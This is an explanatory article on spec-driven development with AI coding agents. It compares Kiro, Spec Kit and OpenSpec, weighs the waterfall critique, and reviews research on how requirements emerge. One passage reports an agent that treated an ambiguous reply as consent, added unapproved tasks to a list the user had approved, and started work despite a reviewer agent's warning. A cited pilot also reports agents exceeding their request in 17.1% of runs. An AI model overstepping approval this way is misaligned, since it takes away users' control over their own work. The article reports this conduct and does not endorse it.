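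All of these experiments test rules that specify what the agent should do or avoid. The club's statement that many members are over 70 is different because the agent has to decide how to act on it. It might choose larger buttons, plainer wording or a longer time limit for completing a booking. To score those choices, researchers would need someone from the club to look at the page.

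## How does spec-driven development turn a request into code?

With a spec-driven tool, the agent turns the user's request into a series of documents before writing code. It drafts each document from the one before it, starting with what the software must do and ending with a list of coding tasks. The developer can correct each document before the agent goes on. The three leading tools are Amazon's Kiro, GitHub's Spec Kit, and OpenSpec from the start-up Fission AI. In July 2026, Agarwal and colleagues found Kiro's files in 12,910 public repositories, Spec Kit's in 10,619 and OpenSpec's in 8,926.

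Kiro comes with its own agent and code editor. Spec Kit and OpenSpec add commands to an agent the developer already uses, such as Claude Code or Codex.

### The tennis club's request in Kiro

Suppose the club's secretary asks Kiro for a page where members can book courts and cancel their bookings. In the sequence that Kiro's *Requirements-First Workflow* sets out, the agent first drafts a file called `requirements.md`. It contains user stories, which are short statements of who wants something and why, and acceptance criteria for each story. The criteria follow a fixed pattern: WHEN something happens, THE SYSTEM SHALL respond in a stated way. For the club, one part of the file might look like this:

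```
Requirement 2: Cancel a booking
As a member, I want to cancel a court I can't use,
so that someone else can play.

2.1 WHEN a member cancels at least 24 hours before the start
    THE SYSTEM SHALL cancel the booking free of charge
2.2 WHEN a member cancels less than 24 hours before the start
    THE SYSTEM SHALL charge the court fee
2.3 WHEN a member cancels
    THE SYSTEM SHALL let other members book the court
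```

The secretary's request gave no deadline, so the 24 hours is the agent's guess unless the secretary supplied it along the way. Kiro instructs the user to check the draft for completeness and add missing cases before confirming it. The secretary can see a wrong number in the draft, but nothing in these lines would remind them that members sometimes bring guests. According to Kiro's *Feature Specs*, the user can also ask for a separate analysis that looks for contradictions, ambiguities and gaps in the requirements.

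Once the secretary confirms the requirements, the agent drafts `design.md`, which covers the structure of the program, its data, its handling of errors and its tests. After a second confirmation it drafts `tasks.md`. Shortened, the two files might contain:

```
design.md
Store the time of each cancellation in the bookings table.
One function compares it with the start time and returns the fee.
The page shows the fee before the member confirms.
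```

tasks.md
[ ] 1. Add the cancellation time to the bookings table (2.1, 2.2)
[ ] 2. Write the fee function and its tests (2.1, 2.2)
[ ] 3. Release the court after a cancellation (2.3)
[ ] 4. Add the cancel button and show the fee (2.1, 2.2, 2.3)
```

The numbers in brackets link each task to the criteria it serves. The user can run the tasks one at a time or have Kiro run them all. In the second case, according to Kiro's *Specs*, Kiro works out which tasks depend on others and runs the independent ones at the same time. Here the agent could work on tasks 2 and 3 at the same time after finishing task 1.

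The files stay in the repository after the code is finished. Kiro's *Best practices* recommends that a team keep one spec for each feature and revise it as requirements change. If the committee later shortened the notice period to 12 hours, a volunteer would edit criteria 2.1 and 2.2, ask Kiro to update the design to match, and then have it create the new tasks.

Kiro also has a shorter route, Quick Spec, in which the user answers some questions at the start and the agent then writes all three documents without stopping for approval. Kiro recommends this for well-understood features where the user trusts the agent's output. Another variant, for projects with strict technical limits such as a maximum response time, starts with the design and derives the requirements from it.

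### How Spec Kit and OpenSpec differ

Spec Kit starts with a file of principles for the whole project, called the constitution, which serves much the same purpose as an instruction file. For each change, the developer then runs a series of commands, the first of which produces the spec. In its September 2025 launch announcement, *Spec-driven development with AI*, GitHub advised developers to describe what they want and why at this stage, and to save technical direction for the next command, which produces the plan. Further commands split the plan into tasks and carry them out.

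Optional commands check the documents along the way. Microsoft's *Examine the GitHub Spec Kit* describes one in which the agent asks questions about the spec and updates it with the developer's answers. Another looks for inconsistencies between the spec, plan, tasks and constitution. GitHub's *Spec Kit* sequence now ends with a command that compares the finished code with the spec, plan and tasks. The developer repeats the task and coding steps until this command reports that the code matches them.

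OpenSpec has fewer steps. According to Fission-AI's *OpenSpec*, one command drafts a proposal explaining the change, along with the requirements it adds or alters, a design and a task list. A second writes the code, and a third archives the change. The developer can edit any of the documents at any time.

OpenSpec's archive step merges the new requirements into a library of living specs and moves the documents for the change into an archive. The start-up investor Y Combinator describes the living specs as documentation of how the system actually works. If the club used OpenSpec and shortened its notice period from 24 hours to 12, the living spec would list 12 hours. The archive would hold the change record that introduced the 24-hour period and the one that replaced it.

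The table compares the three tools. The lengths are medians from the repositories that Agarwal and colleagues studied most closely.

| | Kiro | Spec Kit | OpenSpec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents, all drafted by the agent | Requirements, design, tasks | Constitution once, then spec, plan and tasks | Proposal, change spec, design, tasks |
| Where a person approves | Between phases, except in Quick Spec | By running the next command | No approval required before coding |
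| Checking code against the spec | Optional tests derived from the requirements | On request | On request |
| After the code is finished | Living spec for each feature | The team decides | Living spec and archived change record |
| Median length of a spec | 877 words | 1,286 words | 527 words (living), 292 (archived) |

An approval step protects the user only if the agent waits for it and interprets the answer correctly. Abdo and Brom (2026), in *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*, examined the logs of a workflow they had built for Claude Code, in which the user must approve every document. Almost all of the workflow's controls were instructions to the model they were meant to restrain. In one case, the agent asked whether to replace the figures in a book chapter, took an ambiguous reply as consent, and added four tasks to a list the user had already approved. A reviewer agent warned that nobody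 had approved the new tasks. The first agent edited the tasks and started work within two minutes, and the users later had the replacement reversed.

The reviewing agent in that workflow also reported many faults in the documents themselves. On first review, it reported at least one fault serious enough to block progress in 15 of 20 documents across four projects, including every spec. Common faults were technical claims without evidence and acceptance criteria that depended on opinion. Abdo and Brom had no independent way to tell how many of these faults were real, and the reviewer listed faults in all but 5 of its 111 reports.

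### Three levels of reliance on the spec

The tools also differ in how much authority the spec keeps once the code exists. In *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development*, Böckeler distinguishes three levels:

- **Spec-first:** the developer writes a spec before the code and uses it for the task at hand.
- **Spec-anchored:** the team keeps the spec afterwards and updates it whenever the feature changes.
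- **Spec-as-source:** people edit only the spec, and a tool generates the code from it.

Each level includes the one before. In October 2025, Böckeler judged that Kiro and Spec Kit were both spec-first in practice, although GitHub had referred to living specs in its announcement. Kiro's documentation has since added instructions for keeping a feature's spec up to date, and in June 2026 Spec Kit's documentation began to cover the choice between updating a spec and leaving it as a record. OpenSpec is spec-anchored by design, because it keeps a library of living specs. A team can still use any of these tools in a spec-first way by never reopening the spec once the feature is built.

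The start-up Tessl launched the best-known spec-as-source tool for coding agents, its Framework, in closed beta in September 2025. In the version that Böckeler tried, each spec corresponded to one code file, with a comment at the top warning people not to edit the code. Böckeler got different results when generating code from the same spec several times, but making the spec more specific made them more repeatable. This variation matters most at the third level, because the tool may rewrite the code from scratch after every edit to the spec. If the club's spec didn't mention guests, one version of the page might allow them and the next might not.

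Tessl no longer offers this way of working. The company paused development of the Framework in 2025 and removed it from its command-line tool, according to the conference page for a talk by one of its staff, *Coding Agents Don't Scale Themselves. Neither Do Your Teams* (Debois, 2026). Tessl now sells a platform for managing skills, which are reusable instructions that an agent loads when it needs them. Its founder still believes that developers will increasingly program through text. The keynote *AI Native DevCon 2026 London* (Podjarny, 2026) presents specs as one of three kinds of text that guide a model, alongside policies and workflows.

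Spec-as-source is much older than coding agents, and it works well in some fields. *Spec-Driven Development* (Piskala, 2026) gives the example of car engineers who design control systems as Simulink models, test them in simulation, and then generate C code that nobody edits by hand. This method relies on a precise notation and a code generator that engineers trust. Böckeler worked on projects that tried something similar for business software, using diagrams or special-purpose languages, and recalls that the approach never caught on because it had too much overhead and too many constraints. Language models remove the need for a special language, but such a language also let software check whether a spec was valid and complete, which is much harder with ordinary prose.

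### What tool makers prescribe and what developers do

Agarwal and colleagues compared the makers' advice with developers' habits. They interviewed 21 practitioners, eight of whom had built and released a spec-driven tool, and analysed 99 relevant posts and comments from Reddit. They also collected 470,795 files named `spec.md` or `specs.md` from 73,030 public repositories. (Kiro uses different file names. Its 32,972 requirements documents bring the total to the 503,767 specs mentioned earlier.)

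Many of those repositories hold homework, copied templates or brief experiments, so for closer study the researchers kept 266 that had at least ten stars, a recognised open-source licence and at least ten commits to their specs. OpenSpec produced 78.4% of the files in this sample, so the totals largely reflect how people use OpenSpec.

The makers and users disagreed about whether a spec should include implementation detail. Six of the eight makers kept it out, while 11 of the 13 users included it, either routinely or when a task seemed to need it. The files resemble the users' accounts. Some implementation detail appears in 77.6% of specs, and in 58.2% it fills a section or more. Under both Spec Kit's and OpenSpec's instructions, such detail belongs elsewhere, yet it fills a section or more in 88% of Spec Kit's specs and 75% of OpenSpec's living specs. The language model that judged the documents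 had to support each label with a quotation. Nearly all the quotations were genuine, but the model may have misinterpreted some of them.

Some users added the detail to describe internal interfaces that the agent could not have inferred, and one team spelled out the method wherever it expected the agent to do badly. It can also be hard to tell which document a decision belongs in. In the tennis club's example, the line about showing the fee before the member confirms is in the design, but members would care about it more than anything else there.

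Implementation detail also gives a spec more ways to become outdated. Three quarters of the specs that contain such detail name classes, functions, files, data structures or library versions. A developer who reorganises the code may change all of these without changing what the software does.

Developers use specs mainly for new features. An estimated 82.0% of specs in the sample describe a new feature and 16.5% describe a fix, with some describing both. Only a few practitioners used a spec for every task. Most skipped specs for small changes, bugs and one-off scripts, and one said there was no time for one during an urgent repair to a live system. Specs can overcomplicate small fixes, as in Böckeler's trial, where Kiro turned a small bug into four user stories with 16 acceptance criteria. Kiro now has a separate kind of spec for bugs, and according to its documentation, a quick fix in chat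 is acceptable for simple ones.

Makers and users also differed in what they did with old specs. Five of the eight makers kept living specs, while users were split among keeping living specs, keeping change records and throwing specs away. The 81.5% figure for spec files with a single recorded commit exaggerates how rarely people revise them, because the researchers' commit histories do not follow a file when it moves, and OpenSpec moves every change it archives. A developer could revise a change spec five times, archive it and leave only one commit in the data.

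OpenSpec's living specs stay in place when a change is complete, so they give a better idea of how often teams revise a spec. Of these specs, 47.4% have a single commit and 30.2% have three or more. Even these figures don't measure how accurate the specs are, because a commit may only correct a typo, and the spec for a feature that never changes needs no revision.

Only two of the 21 interviewees used a spec-driven development tool with its default settings, and the rest extended a tool or built their own. Seven moved through the phases one at a time, approving each, although some only skimmed the documents. Ten approved the spec and then let the agent build with little supervision. Three specified the whole system before any code existed, sometimes over months. This practice leads critics to compare spec-driven development with the older waterfall method.

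### Benefits and costs that practitioners reported

Eighteen of the 21 interviewees told Agarwal and colleagues that specs made agents' work more reliable. Users described less debugging and rework, and said they could give agents larger tasks with less supervision. They could not tell how much of the improvement came from specs, because the models had improved over the same months. One user attributed most of the gains to better models, and another found direct prompting "way better" than detailed plans.

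In a few organisations, specs also helped people outside the development team. A product owner told one interviewee, "Now I see what my developers are doing." Teams of only developers noticed less difference, and for people working alone, the spec improved communication only with the agent.

The main drawback is extra work before coding starts. One team that compared spec-driven development with direct prompting wrote on Reddit that spec-driven runs typically used two to three times as many tokens and took about twice as long. After months of use, the team concluded, "We couldn't prove it improved the code." The team published no data, but its account fits the interviews, in which 14 people raised the cost of tokens or models and one complained that planning took 80% of the tokens. Seven interviewees said that specs saved tokens or rework later.

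Spec-driven development also takes developers' time and attention. Several users found the long specs that agents write tiring to read, while some tool makers said that reviewing a short spec spared them from reviewing code. Böckeler tried Spec Kit on a medium-sized feature and gave up before finishing it. Böckeler estimated that running the tool and reviewing its documents had already taken about as long as building the whole feature with ordinary AI assistance would have taken.

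The extra documents did not always prevent errors either. During planning, Spec Kit's research step described classes that already existed in Böckeler's project. The agent later mistook those descriptions for new requirements and wrote the classes again. Most of the practitioners in the interviews and Reddit posts had also seen implementation drift or spec decay.

### Does the benefit come from the spec or from the thinking?

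Agarwal and colleagues suggest that using a spec may improve on an unplanned chat mostly because developers have to work out what they want before they hand over the task, and less because of the document itself. One interviewee said that writing a spec "clarifies the objective even to yourself", and another read each draft asking, "is that what I want?"

Since agents draft most specs, developers do much of this thinking while answering questions and correcting the draft. On this account, a developer who approves a spec without reading it would get little from it. Thinking the task through in an agent's plan mode, or on paper, would give a developer most of the benefit without a spec-driven tool. A tool such as Quick Spec would depend heavily on its opening questions, because the user may not have to decide anything else.

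But the text must matter to some extent. In the experiment by Gloaguen and colleagues, agents solved many more tasks after a language model that had seen the solutions filled out the task descriptions, without any further thought from a developer. The two explanations are compatible, since forethought may produce the missing details, which the agent then reads in the spec. In the tennis club example, the secretary has to remember the 24-hour rule and put it where the agent can read it.

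Agarwal and colleagues propose an experiment to test whether a spec helps because writing it makes the developer think ahead or because the agent reads it. It has three conditions. In the first, a developer writes a spec and the agent receives it. In the second, the developer writes a spec but the agent doesn't receive it. In the third, nobody writes one. If thinking ahead is what helps, the second group should do nearly as well as the first, because those developers would give clearer instructions even without the document. If the agent needs the text, the second group should do no better than the third.

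Nobody appears to have published such an experiment, or a simpler controlled comparison of a full spec-driven workflow with direct prompting on the same tasks. Piskala mentions controlled studies in which specs refined by people cut errors in generated code by up to 50%, but the claim is about refined specs in general, not the workflows of Kiro, Spec Kit or OpenSpec. The earlier research that Agarwal and colleagues review includes a study of four projects, a course with 14 students and two frameworks that their inventors tested on their own systems. The largest study they cite covers 88,052 pull requests, but it identifies spec-driven work by signs such as a linked issue or a reference to a design document, which could appear in a project that uses none of these tools. Abdo and Brom followed nine pieces of work through their own workflow, without a comparison group.

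A controlled pilot by Qu and colleagues, cited by Abdo and Brom, tested one part of a spec, the statement of what lies outside the task. The pilot ran Claude Code with the model GLM-4.6 on 76 pairs of harmless tasks. When the prompt ended with a passage stating what the agent was authorised to do and what was out of scope, the agent never went beyond the request. Without that passage, it went beyond the request in 17.1% of runs. The passage was part of the prompt, so a developer could get the same protection by typing it into the chat.

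## Does writing the specification first bring back waterfall?

A waterfall project runs as a single sequence of phases, and the team finishes each one, such as writing requirements, before starting the next. Critics of spec-driven development say it revives this method, which many programmers abandoned for short cycles of building and feedback. Spec-driven tools do put writing before coding, but most of waterfall's harm came from other features, which a team using these tools can avoid or bring back.

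### What Royce recommended

Accounts of waterfall usually start with Royce's *Managing the Development of Large Software Systems* (1970), although the paper never uses the word. It shows the development of a large program as seven steps: system requirements, software requirements, analysis, program design, coding, testing and operations.

Royce believed in this sequence but warned that going through it only once "is risky and invites failure". The team first observes how fast the program runs and how much storage it needs during testing, near the end. If the program is too slow, a small patch rarely helps. The team has to change the design so much that the requirements behind it no longer hold. The project is then back at the beginning, and Royce expected it to overrun its schedule or budget by up to 100%.

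One of Royce's remedies was to build a new program twice and give the customer the second version. A team with 30 months might spend 10 of them on a pilot, and a team with 12 months might spend three. Royce also wanted the customer to take part formally at three points after the requirements were set, because people interpret a design differently "even after previous agreement". But Royce still wanted extensive documentation for software. A 30-page specification would be enough for a $5 million hardware device, while software at the same price needed more than a thousand pages.

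How this advice turned into a single pass is disputed. C++ Report's *Iterative and Incremental Development* (1999) suggests that managers may have copied one or two of Royce's diagrams and ignored the text. *Who's Afraid of The Big Bad Waterfall?* calls most opinions about where waterfall came from "wildly inaccurate".

### What the Agile Manifesto objected to

In February 2001, 17 people met at a ski resort in Utah to discuss alternatives to heavyweight, document-driven development. The statement they wrote there, *Manifesto for Agile Software Development* (Beck, Beedle and colleagues, 2001), puts working software ahead of comprehensive documentation, adapting to change ahead of keeping to a plan, people ahead of processes, and cooperation with the customer ahead of contracts. They still saw value in documentation, plans, processes and contracts.

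*History: The Agile Manifesto* (Highsmith, 2001) explains that the group accepted documentation, "but not hundreds of pages of never-maintained and rarely-used tomes". Under the manifesto's accompanying principles, quoted in *Principled Agile*, teams should welcome changed requirements even late in a project and deliver working software at intervals of a couple of weeks to a couple of months, the shorter the better. A team that writes a 500-word spec and has the feature running by the evening easily meets that schedule.

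### The charge

Zaninotto (2025), in *Spec-Driven Development: The Waterfall Strikes Back*, argues that developers should skip the spec and ask the agent for one small thing at a time. Zaninotto founded the software company Marmelab. As Zaninotto and other critics present it, the argument has three premises:

1. A spec demands decisions before anyone has the knowledge to make them. Difficult cases and the quirks of old code only come to light during the work, so a longer spec mostly adds guesses.
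2. Reviewing the documents costs more time than it saves.
3. Agents have made code so cheap that building in small steps, and correcting each one, is the faster route.

The first premise is hard to deny for anything people must see before they can judge it. Agents can also make a wrong guess take more work to fix, because they may build a lot on it before anyone notices. But the premise only partly fits Zaninotto's own experience, in which spec-driven tools did best on brand-new projects, where a team presumably knows least about what it wants. They did worst in large existing codebases, where they often missed functions that needed updating. There the tools lacked information about the code, which a better search could have found, whereas searching the tennis club's repository would not reveal what its members want.

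For the second premise, Zaninotto gives the example of a developer who used Spec Kit to add the current date to a time-tracking app. The tool produced eight files with 1,300 lines of text. Zaninotto adds that the technical documents often already contain code, so developers review it there and then again in the finished program.

Other reports support this complaint about length. *Technology Radar* (2025), a regular assessment of new tools by the software consultancy Thoughtworks, noted that some spec-driven tools generate long files that are hard to review. Thoughtworks' *GitHub Spec Kit* (2026) reports that the consultancy's own teams also complained of wordy documents, though limiting the number of generated files helped. One team also found that working in stages revealed problems earlier. Most of the teams were working on existing systems, where Zaninotto had found the tools nearly unusable.

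InfoQ's *When Spec-Driven Development Pays Off* distinguishes using a spec to review code from using one to generate it. Reviewers who had a spec to compare with the code were more confident in their reviews but no better at finding bugs, and the comparison took measurable time. Writing the spec first and generating the code from it in a fresh step did change the outcome. A spec may therefore be worth more to the agent than to the person checking its work.

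The evidence for the third premise is mostly Zaninotto's project, a 3D sculpting tool built with Claude Code in about 10 hours without a spec. Zaninotto's requests were short and often vague, and some led to dead ends. The method was to pick the riskiest assumption about the product, build the simplest experiment to test it, and repeat. This suits a developer who is also the user and can see at once whether the result is right. The tennis club's volunteer would have to show each step to the secretary, who might have to ask the committee, and faster coding would not make the committee meet more often.

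### What defenders reply

Brooker (2026), in *Spec Driven Development isn't Waterfall*, argues that developers don't need to complete a spec before coding, and probably shouldn't. On this view, a team still works in cycles, but in each cycle it revises the spec and has the agent update the code to match. Brooker is an engineer at Amazon Web Services and has written for Kiro's blog, so the article describes how someone on the toolmaker's side intends people to work and doesn't show how often they work that way.

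In the Thoughtworks article *Spec-driven development*, Liu (2025) says waterfall failed because its feedback cycles were very long. Liu thinks unplanned work with agents is, by contrast, too fast and haphazard, and that a spec slows it to a sensible pace. But Liu concedes that overly formal specs can slow change and feedback, as they did in waterfall's early days.

Another reply is that a team can throw the first version away without losing much. *Make All Your Tokens and Your Brainwork Count* describes building a prototype from a spec, seeing that its screens were confusing, and correcting the spec. More work on the original text would not have revealed the problem. The writer is happy to discard all the code at that early stage and start again. Royce gave similar advice, to build the program twice, but the pilot no longer takes 10 months.

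Yeret, who advises companies on agile methods, says in *Spec-Driven Development Isn't Waterfall Unless You're Using It That Way* that the answer depends on how long the work covered by a spec will take. A detailed spec is sensible for minutes or hours of work, in Yeret's view. Yeret has also seen teams write specs for days or weeks of work, and recommends that these state outcomes and assumptions and leave the details until later.

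The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Zaninotto on one side and Brooker and Yeret on the other all want small steps, but they differ over whether each step is worth writing a document for.

### Four features that waterfall combined

A waterfall project had four features that a spec-driven project may or may not share:

- the team writes down what it wants before it codes;
- it handles a large batch of work in one pass;
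- someone formally signs off each document;
- going back to change an earlier decision is expensive.

Spec-driven development by definition puts writing before coding, so all of these tools do it. This order does little harm on its own. Royce thought a small program needed only analysis followed by coding if its builders were also its users. An agent's plan mode also puts writing before coding, and Zaninotto complains that spec-driven tools usually add little to the plan mode and task list that most agents already have.

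The amount that teams specify at once varies much more. Of the 21 practitioners whom Agarwal and colleagues interviewed, 13 wrote specs for individual changes, as Spec Kit and OpenSpec prescribe. Atlassian's *Spec Driven Development with Rovo Dev* tells the agent to break a large request into small steps that a person can check separately. But the tools also let a team specify everything at once, as three of the interviewees did. GitHub's *What is Spec-Driven Development?* lists building whole applications from high-level requirements as one use of Spec Kit.

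Teams using the tools also have a reason to make batches larger. Brooker reports the biggest gains in speed where agents can run alone for long periods, and an agent needs a fuller spec to do that. A large batch used to take months, but an agent can now produce that much code in a day or two. The user sees the result quickly, but it may contain dozens of wrong assumptions that someone has to find. One interviewee described agents producing "a thousand lines of changes in one operation" and added, "I'm not reading it."

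The tools require little sign-off. The developer usually confirms the document and can reopen it a minute later without asking anyone, unlike a customer who has signed a contract. Of 5,979 pull requests that changed a spec, 81.2% also changed code, so colleagues often see the spec only when the code is ready. Stricter approval comes from the organisation around the tool. At one interviewee's company, a technical lead approves every spec, and a rule like that can freeze a document if the lead is slow to approve changes.

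Going back to change the specification has become much easier, at least early on. *An Introduction to Spec-Driven Development*, by engineers at the insurer GEICO, treats code as generated output that follows from the spec. If the club shortens its notice period before the page is live, an agent can change the spec, the fee function and the tests in minutes. After launch, the club may also have to refund members charged under the old rule. Other features may depend on the rule too, and one practitioner warned that a small change "might be related to 10 other features". Someone also has to check the new version, and agents have not made checking easier to the same degree.

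### One wrong assumption in a two-day cycle and in a one-year cycle

Suppose the tennis club's spec assumes that everyone who plays is a member, but members often bring guests, who should pay a fee. Nobody notices the mistake until members try the finished software. That might be after two days if a volunteer builds only the booking page, or after a year if a contractor builds a complete system for bookings, payments, tournaments and accounts.

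The contractor works in the waterfall style. *The Cataract of Software Delivery* (sicpers.info, 2024) explains that this style divides a one-year project by activity. Members have nothing to try until the last phase. The figures below are invented and assume that redoing work takes as long as doing it the first time.

| | Two-day cycle | One-year cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Working days before members try the software | 2 | 240 |
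| Share of the work that relies on the assumption | 50% | 10% |
| Work to redo | 1 day | 24 days |
| How often a two-hour review of the spec must catch such an error to pay for itself | 1 time in 4 | 1 time in 96 |

The mistake does 24 times as much damage in the longer cycle, even though it affects a much smaller share of the work. Royce's three-month pilot would have reduced that damage. If members could have tried it, the contractor would have learned about guests after about 60 working days, before building the final version.

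The last row weakens the case for a spec in short cycles. Assuming an eight-hour working day, a two-hour review in the two-day cycle has to prevent an eight-hour mistake at least once every four cycles to save as much time as it takes. In the one-year cycle, the same review is worthwhile even if it almost never catches anything. If the agent could correct the booking page with only two hours of the volunteer's time, the review would have to catch an error every time.

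Defenders who say that going back takes little work therefore also give developers a reason to skip the spec, as Zaninotto does. They can still argue that a good spec saves several corrections at once, or that it helps whoever changes the page next year. They can also shorten the review. A volunteer who spends 10 minutes reviewing half a page needs to catch such a mistake only once in 48 cycles to make up the time.

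### When the charge holds

The comparison with waterfall is fair when a team writes a large spec, freezes it on approval and shows users nothing until the agent has finished. Suppose the club's committee approves a 40-page spec for the whole website in January, requires a vote for any change, and first sees the site at its annual meeting in the autumn. Even if the agent needs only a few days to write the code, the committee would not discover the wrong assumption about guests until the autumn, when every page had already been built around it.

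The charge fails if the volunteer specifies only cancellations, has the agent build them that afternoon and shows the secretary the result the same evening. The secretary can then correct the spec before anything else depends on it. This process puts writing before coding but has none of waterfall's other three features, and it delivers working software far sooner than the manifesto's principles require.

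A team can also work in short cycles and still lose time to its specs, like the developer who got 1,300 lines of specification for a feature that displays a date. This problem isn't waterfall, because the developer could see the date on the screen the same day and easily change it. The documents were too long for the task, and a shorter spec or a one-line request would have solved the problem.

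## Do users know what they want before they see working software?

Users usually know some of their requirements in advance and discover others when they see or use the software. A requirement can appear late for three reasons, and better questions at the start can address only one of them.

| Why the requirement appears late | Example at the tennis club | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| The user knew it and did not say it | The secretary knows that members bring guests but doesn't mention it | A question before coding starts |
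| The user had not decided | Nobody has considered whether members should see who booked each court | A page to look at and try |
| The world changed | The club loses two courts to building work | Software that is easy to change |

Unsaid wishes are hard to separate from undecided ones, because a question can prompt a decision. If an agent asks whether members may see who booked a court, the secretary might say yes without much thought, then change the answer on seeing the list of names. The matter is settled only if the secretary would give the same answer after trying the page.

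Careful writing brings out some unstated requirements without anyone having to run the software. Kwan and Berry's *Specify First or Build First?* describes an experiment at British Aerospace in which two teams specified the same security gateway. One team worked in ordinary prose and diagrams and sent the customer about 40 questions. The other also described the security functions in a formal notation, which forces the writer to be exact, and sent about 60. A larger share of the second team's questions concerned data and exceptional cases.

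### Decisions that depend on building

*On the inevitable intertwining of specification and implementation* (Swartout and Balzer, 1982) gives two arguments against completing a specification before starting to implement it. Many researchers at the time thought teams should complete the specification first.

First, the available technology may force a change to the specification. The paper's example is a stack, a list from which a program always removes the newest item. If a developer stores the stack in an array, a fixed-size block of memory, it can hold only a limited number of items. The specification then needs a limit that nobody had planned.

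Second, a choice made during implementation may suggest something worth adding. A developer who needs a search command for a text editor might reuse an existing pattern-matching routine. That routine may have useful features that aren't in the specification, and the team may decide to include some of them.

Both could happen at the tennis club. A cheap text-message service might limit messages per day, so the committee would have to decide who gets a reminder. A ready-made calendar might already support weekly repeats, and the committee might then decide to offer regular bookings. The secretary could hardly have answered these questions at the start, because they arise from components the agent had not yet chosen.

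These arguments would hold even if users knew exactly what they wanted. But Barry Boehm, a software engineering researcher, observed that users asked to specify a screen in advance often reply "I'll know it when I see it", which he abbreviated to IKIWISI. Such users can judge a screen in seconds but can't describe a good one beforehand.

### Seven teams build the same product

Boehm, Gray and Seewaldt (1984) compared specifying with prototyping in a graduate course at the University of California, Los Angeles. Seven teams of two or three students had 10 weeks to build the same program, which estimates the effort and time a software project will need. Four teams wrote a requirements specification by week 3 and a design specification by week 6. The other three skipped both documents and demonstrated a prototype in week 5. The course leaders gave all the teams feedback on what they had produced.

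Mathiassen, Seewaldt and Stage (1995), in *Prototyping and Specifying*, give the average results. The researchers rated the finished products from 0 to 10.

| | Specifying teams | Prototyping teams |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of work per team | 584 | 325 |
| Lines of code | 3,391 | 2,064 |
| Lines per hour | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Ease of learning | 3.71 | 4.89 |
| Ease of use | 3.25 | 4.67 |
| Robustness | 5.13 | 3.89 |
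| Functionality | 6.08 | 4.78 |

The prototyping teams needed about 45% less effort and wrote about 40% less code. They wrote code at nearly the same speed as the specifying teams, so they saved time mainly by building less. The specifying teams may have built more because adding a feature seems like little work when a team is still writing the spec. Kwan and Berry report that when someone proposed a new feature, a specifying team would answer, "Sure, that's just another sentence in the spec", while a prototyping team would promise it only if time allowed.

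The specifying teams' extra work gave them products that did more and crashed less, more coherent designs, and code that was easier to integrate. The four ratings add up to almost the same total for both groups, 18.17 and 18.23. Most students said they would prefer to maintain a prototyped product, perhaps because it had less code, even though they thought the specified ones were better designed.

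Seven teams are too few for firm conclusions, and the prototyping teams were more experienced. Their students had programmed for 53 months on average, against 36 in the specifying teams, and had used Pascal, the project's programming language, for 18 months against 7. This extra experience could account for some of the saving in effort.

The task also had no user who was still working out what they wanted. The formulas came from a book by Boehm, and the teams were left to design the screens and file handling. The user interface made up 67% of the specifying teams' code and 74% of the prototyping teams' code. The experiment is therefore better evidence about designing screens than about discovering what a program should do. A task with complicated rules and a small user interface might have favoured the specifying teams.

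In 1990, Mathiassen and colleagues had two teams in Denmark build the same program using both specifications and prototypes. Their programs scored 7.84 for robustness and 7.00 for ease of use, avoiding the weakness of each earlier group. But the Danish teams had better computers, lighter course loads and different raters, and they spent 743 hours each on average, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from combining the methods.

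### How fast requirements change

Requirements volatility is the rate at which requirements are added, removed or changed during a project. A simple monthly measure is:

```
volatility = (added + removed + changed during the month)
             / (requirements at the start of the month)
```

Suppose the tennis club has 50 requirements and one of them changes each month, a volatility of 2%. After a year there have been 12 changes, equal to 24% of the list. Some requirements may change more than once. If each change affects a random requirement, about 11 of the 50 original requirements (1 − 0.98¹², or 21.5%) will have changed at least once. If all the changes were additions at 2% a month, the list would grow by 27%, from 50 to about 63.

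A specification that was perfect in January would be wrong in about a fifth of its lines a year later. With 20 working days in a month, the club would see a change in only one two-day cycle out of ten. A new requirement that appears at the end of such a short cycle is therefore rarely due to a change in the world. More likely, the user had left it unsaid or had not decided on it.

The 2% is an assumption made for the calculation, and a real rate can't always be worked out from published counts of changes. Kwan and Berry describe a study by Damian and colleagues at an Australian software centre that recorded 77 changes, 37 of them during design and 31 during coding. The study doesn't give the size of the project, and 77 changes would transform a list of 100 requirements but hardly affect a list of 5,000.

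Even when the size is known, the measure has two weaknesses. It counts replacing 24 hours with 12 the same as redesigning all payments. It also does not account for the reason for a change, so a rule that the secretary forgot to mention counts the same as a new tax law. A high rate might mean that nobody asked the right questions, or that the business is changing quickly.

### How developers refine requests to agents

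In real sessions, developers ask coding assistants to change existing code much more often than they ask for something new. Tang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Programming by Chat*, analysed 74,998 messages from 11,579 sessions in which 899 developers used Cursor or GitHub Copilot inside a code editor. They found that 24.84% of the messages asked for changes to existing code and 5.86% asked for something new. In 7.21%, some of which also asked for changes, developers redirected the assistant because its code ran but didn't do what they had meant. A language model labelled the messages, and its labels agreed fairly well with those of human annotators.

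Tang and colleagues call this pattern progressive refinement and give several causes. Some developers were correcting an assistant that had not done what they wanted. Others had changed their minds. One asked, "Can we convert back to cmdliner?", a programming library. Others reported a change elsewhere in the system, such as a new database field that a page now had to show. The researchers did not count how often each cause occurred.

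A series of small requests also doesn't prove that the developer was undecided. Someone may know 10 things they want on a page and mention them one at a time because that is an easy way to work. Two thirds of the repositories had a single contributor. These developers were often building for themselves and could look at each result immediately, so they had little reason to write everything down first.

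*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had chosen to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts. With interruptions included, the figure was 50.2%. Across all agents, 59.4% of the code the agents wrote ended up in a commit, and users decided not to keep most of the rest.

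These figures measure friction, which has many causes besides requirements that emerge late. Users discard code that is broken as well as code that does the wrong thing, and the label "correction" covers both supplying missing information and changing the requirements. The survival rate has risen from 44.3% in the dataset's first release, in April 2026, but the sample has since more than tripled and its mix of agents has changed, so the rise may not mean that agents understand users better.

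Classifying whole sessions comes closer to measuring whether users changed their minds. Baumann and colleagues had a language model identify "mind changers", users who mainly changed the goal during the session. They accounted for 4.6% of sessions in which the agent wrote virtually all the committed code, and 8.0% of the other sessions. The most common type was the "expert nitpicker", who kept the same goal but made precise corrections to how the agent carried it out. This suggests that most users know roughly what they want and settle the details late. But the model's label matched the researchers' own in only 69 of 100 test sessions, and a nitpicker may have known a detail all along or noticed it only after seeing the agent's work.

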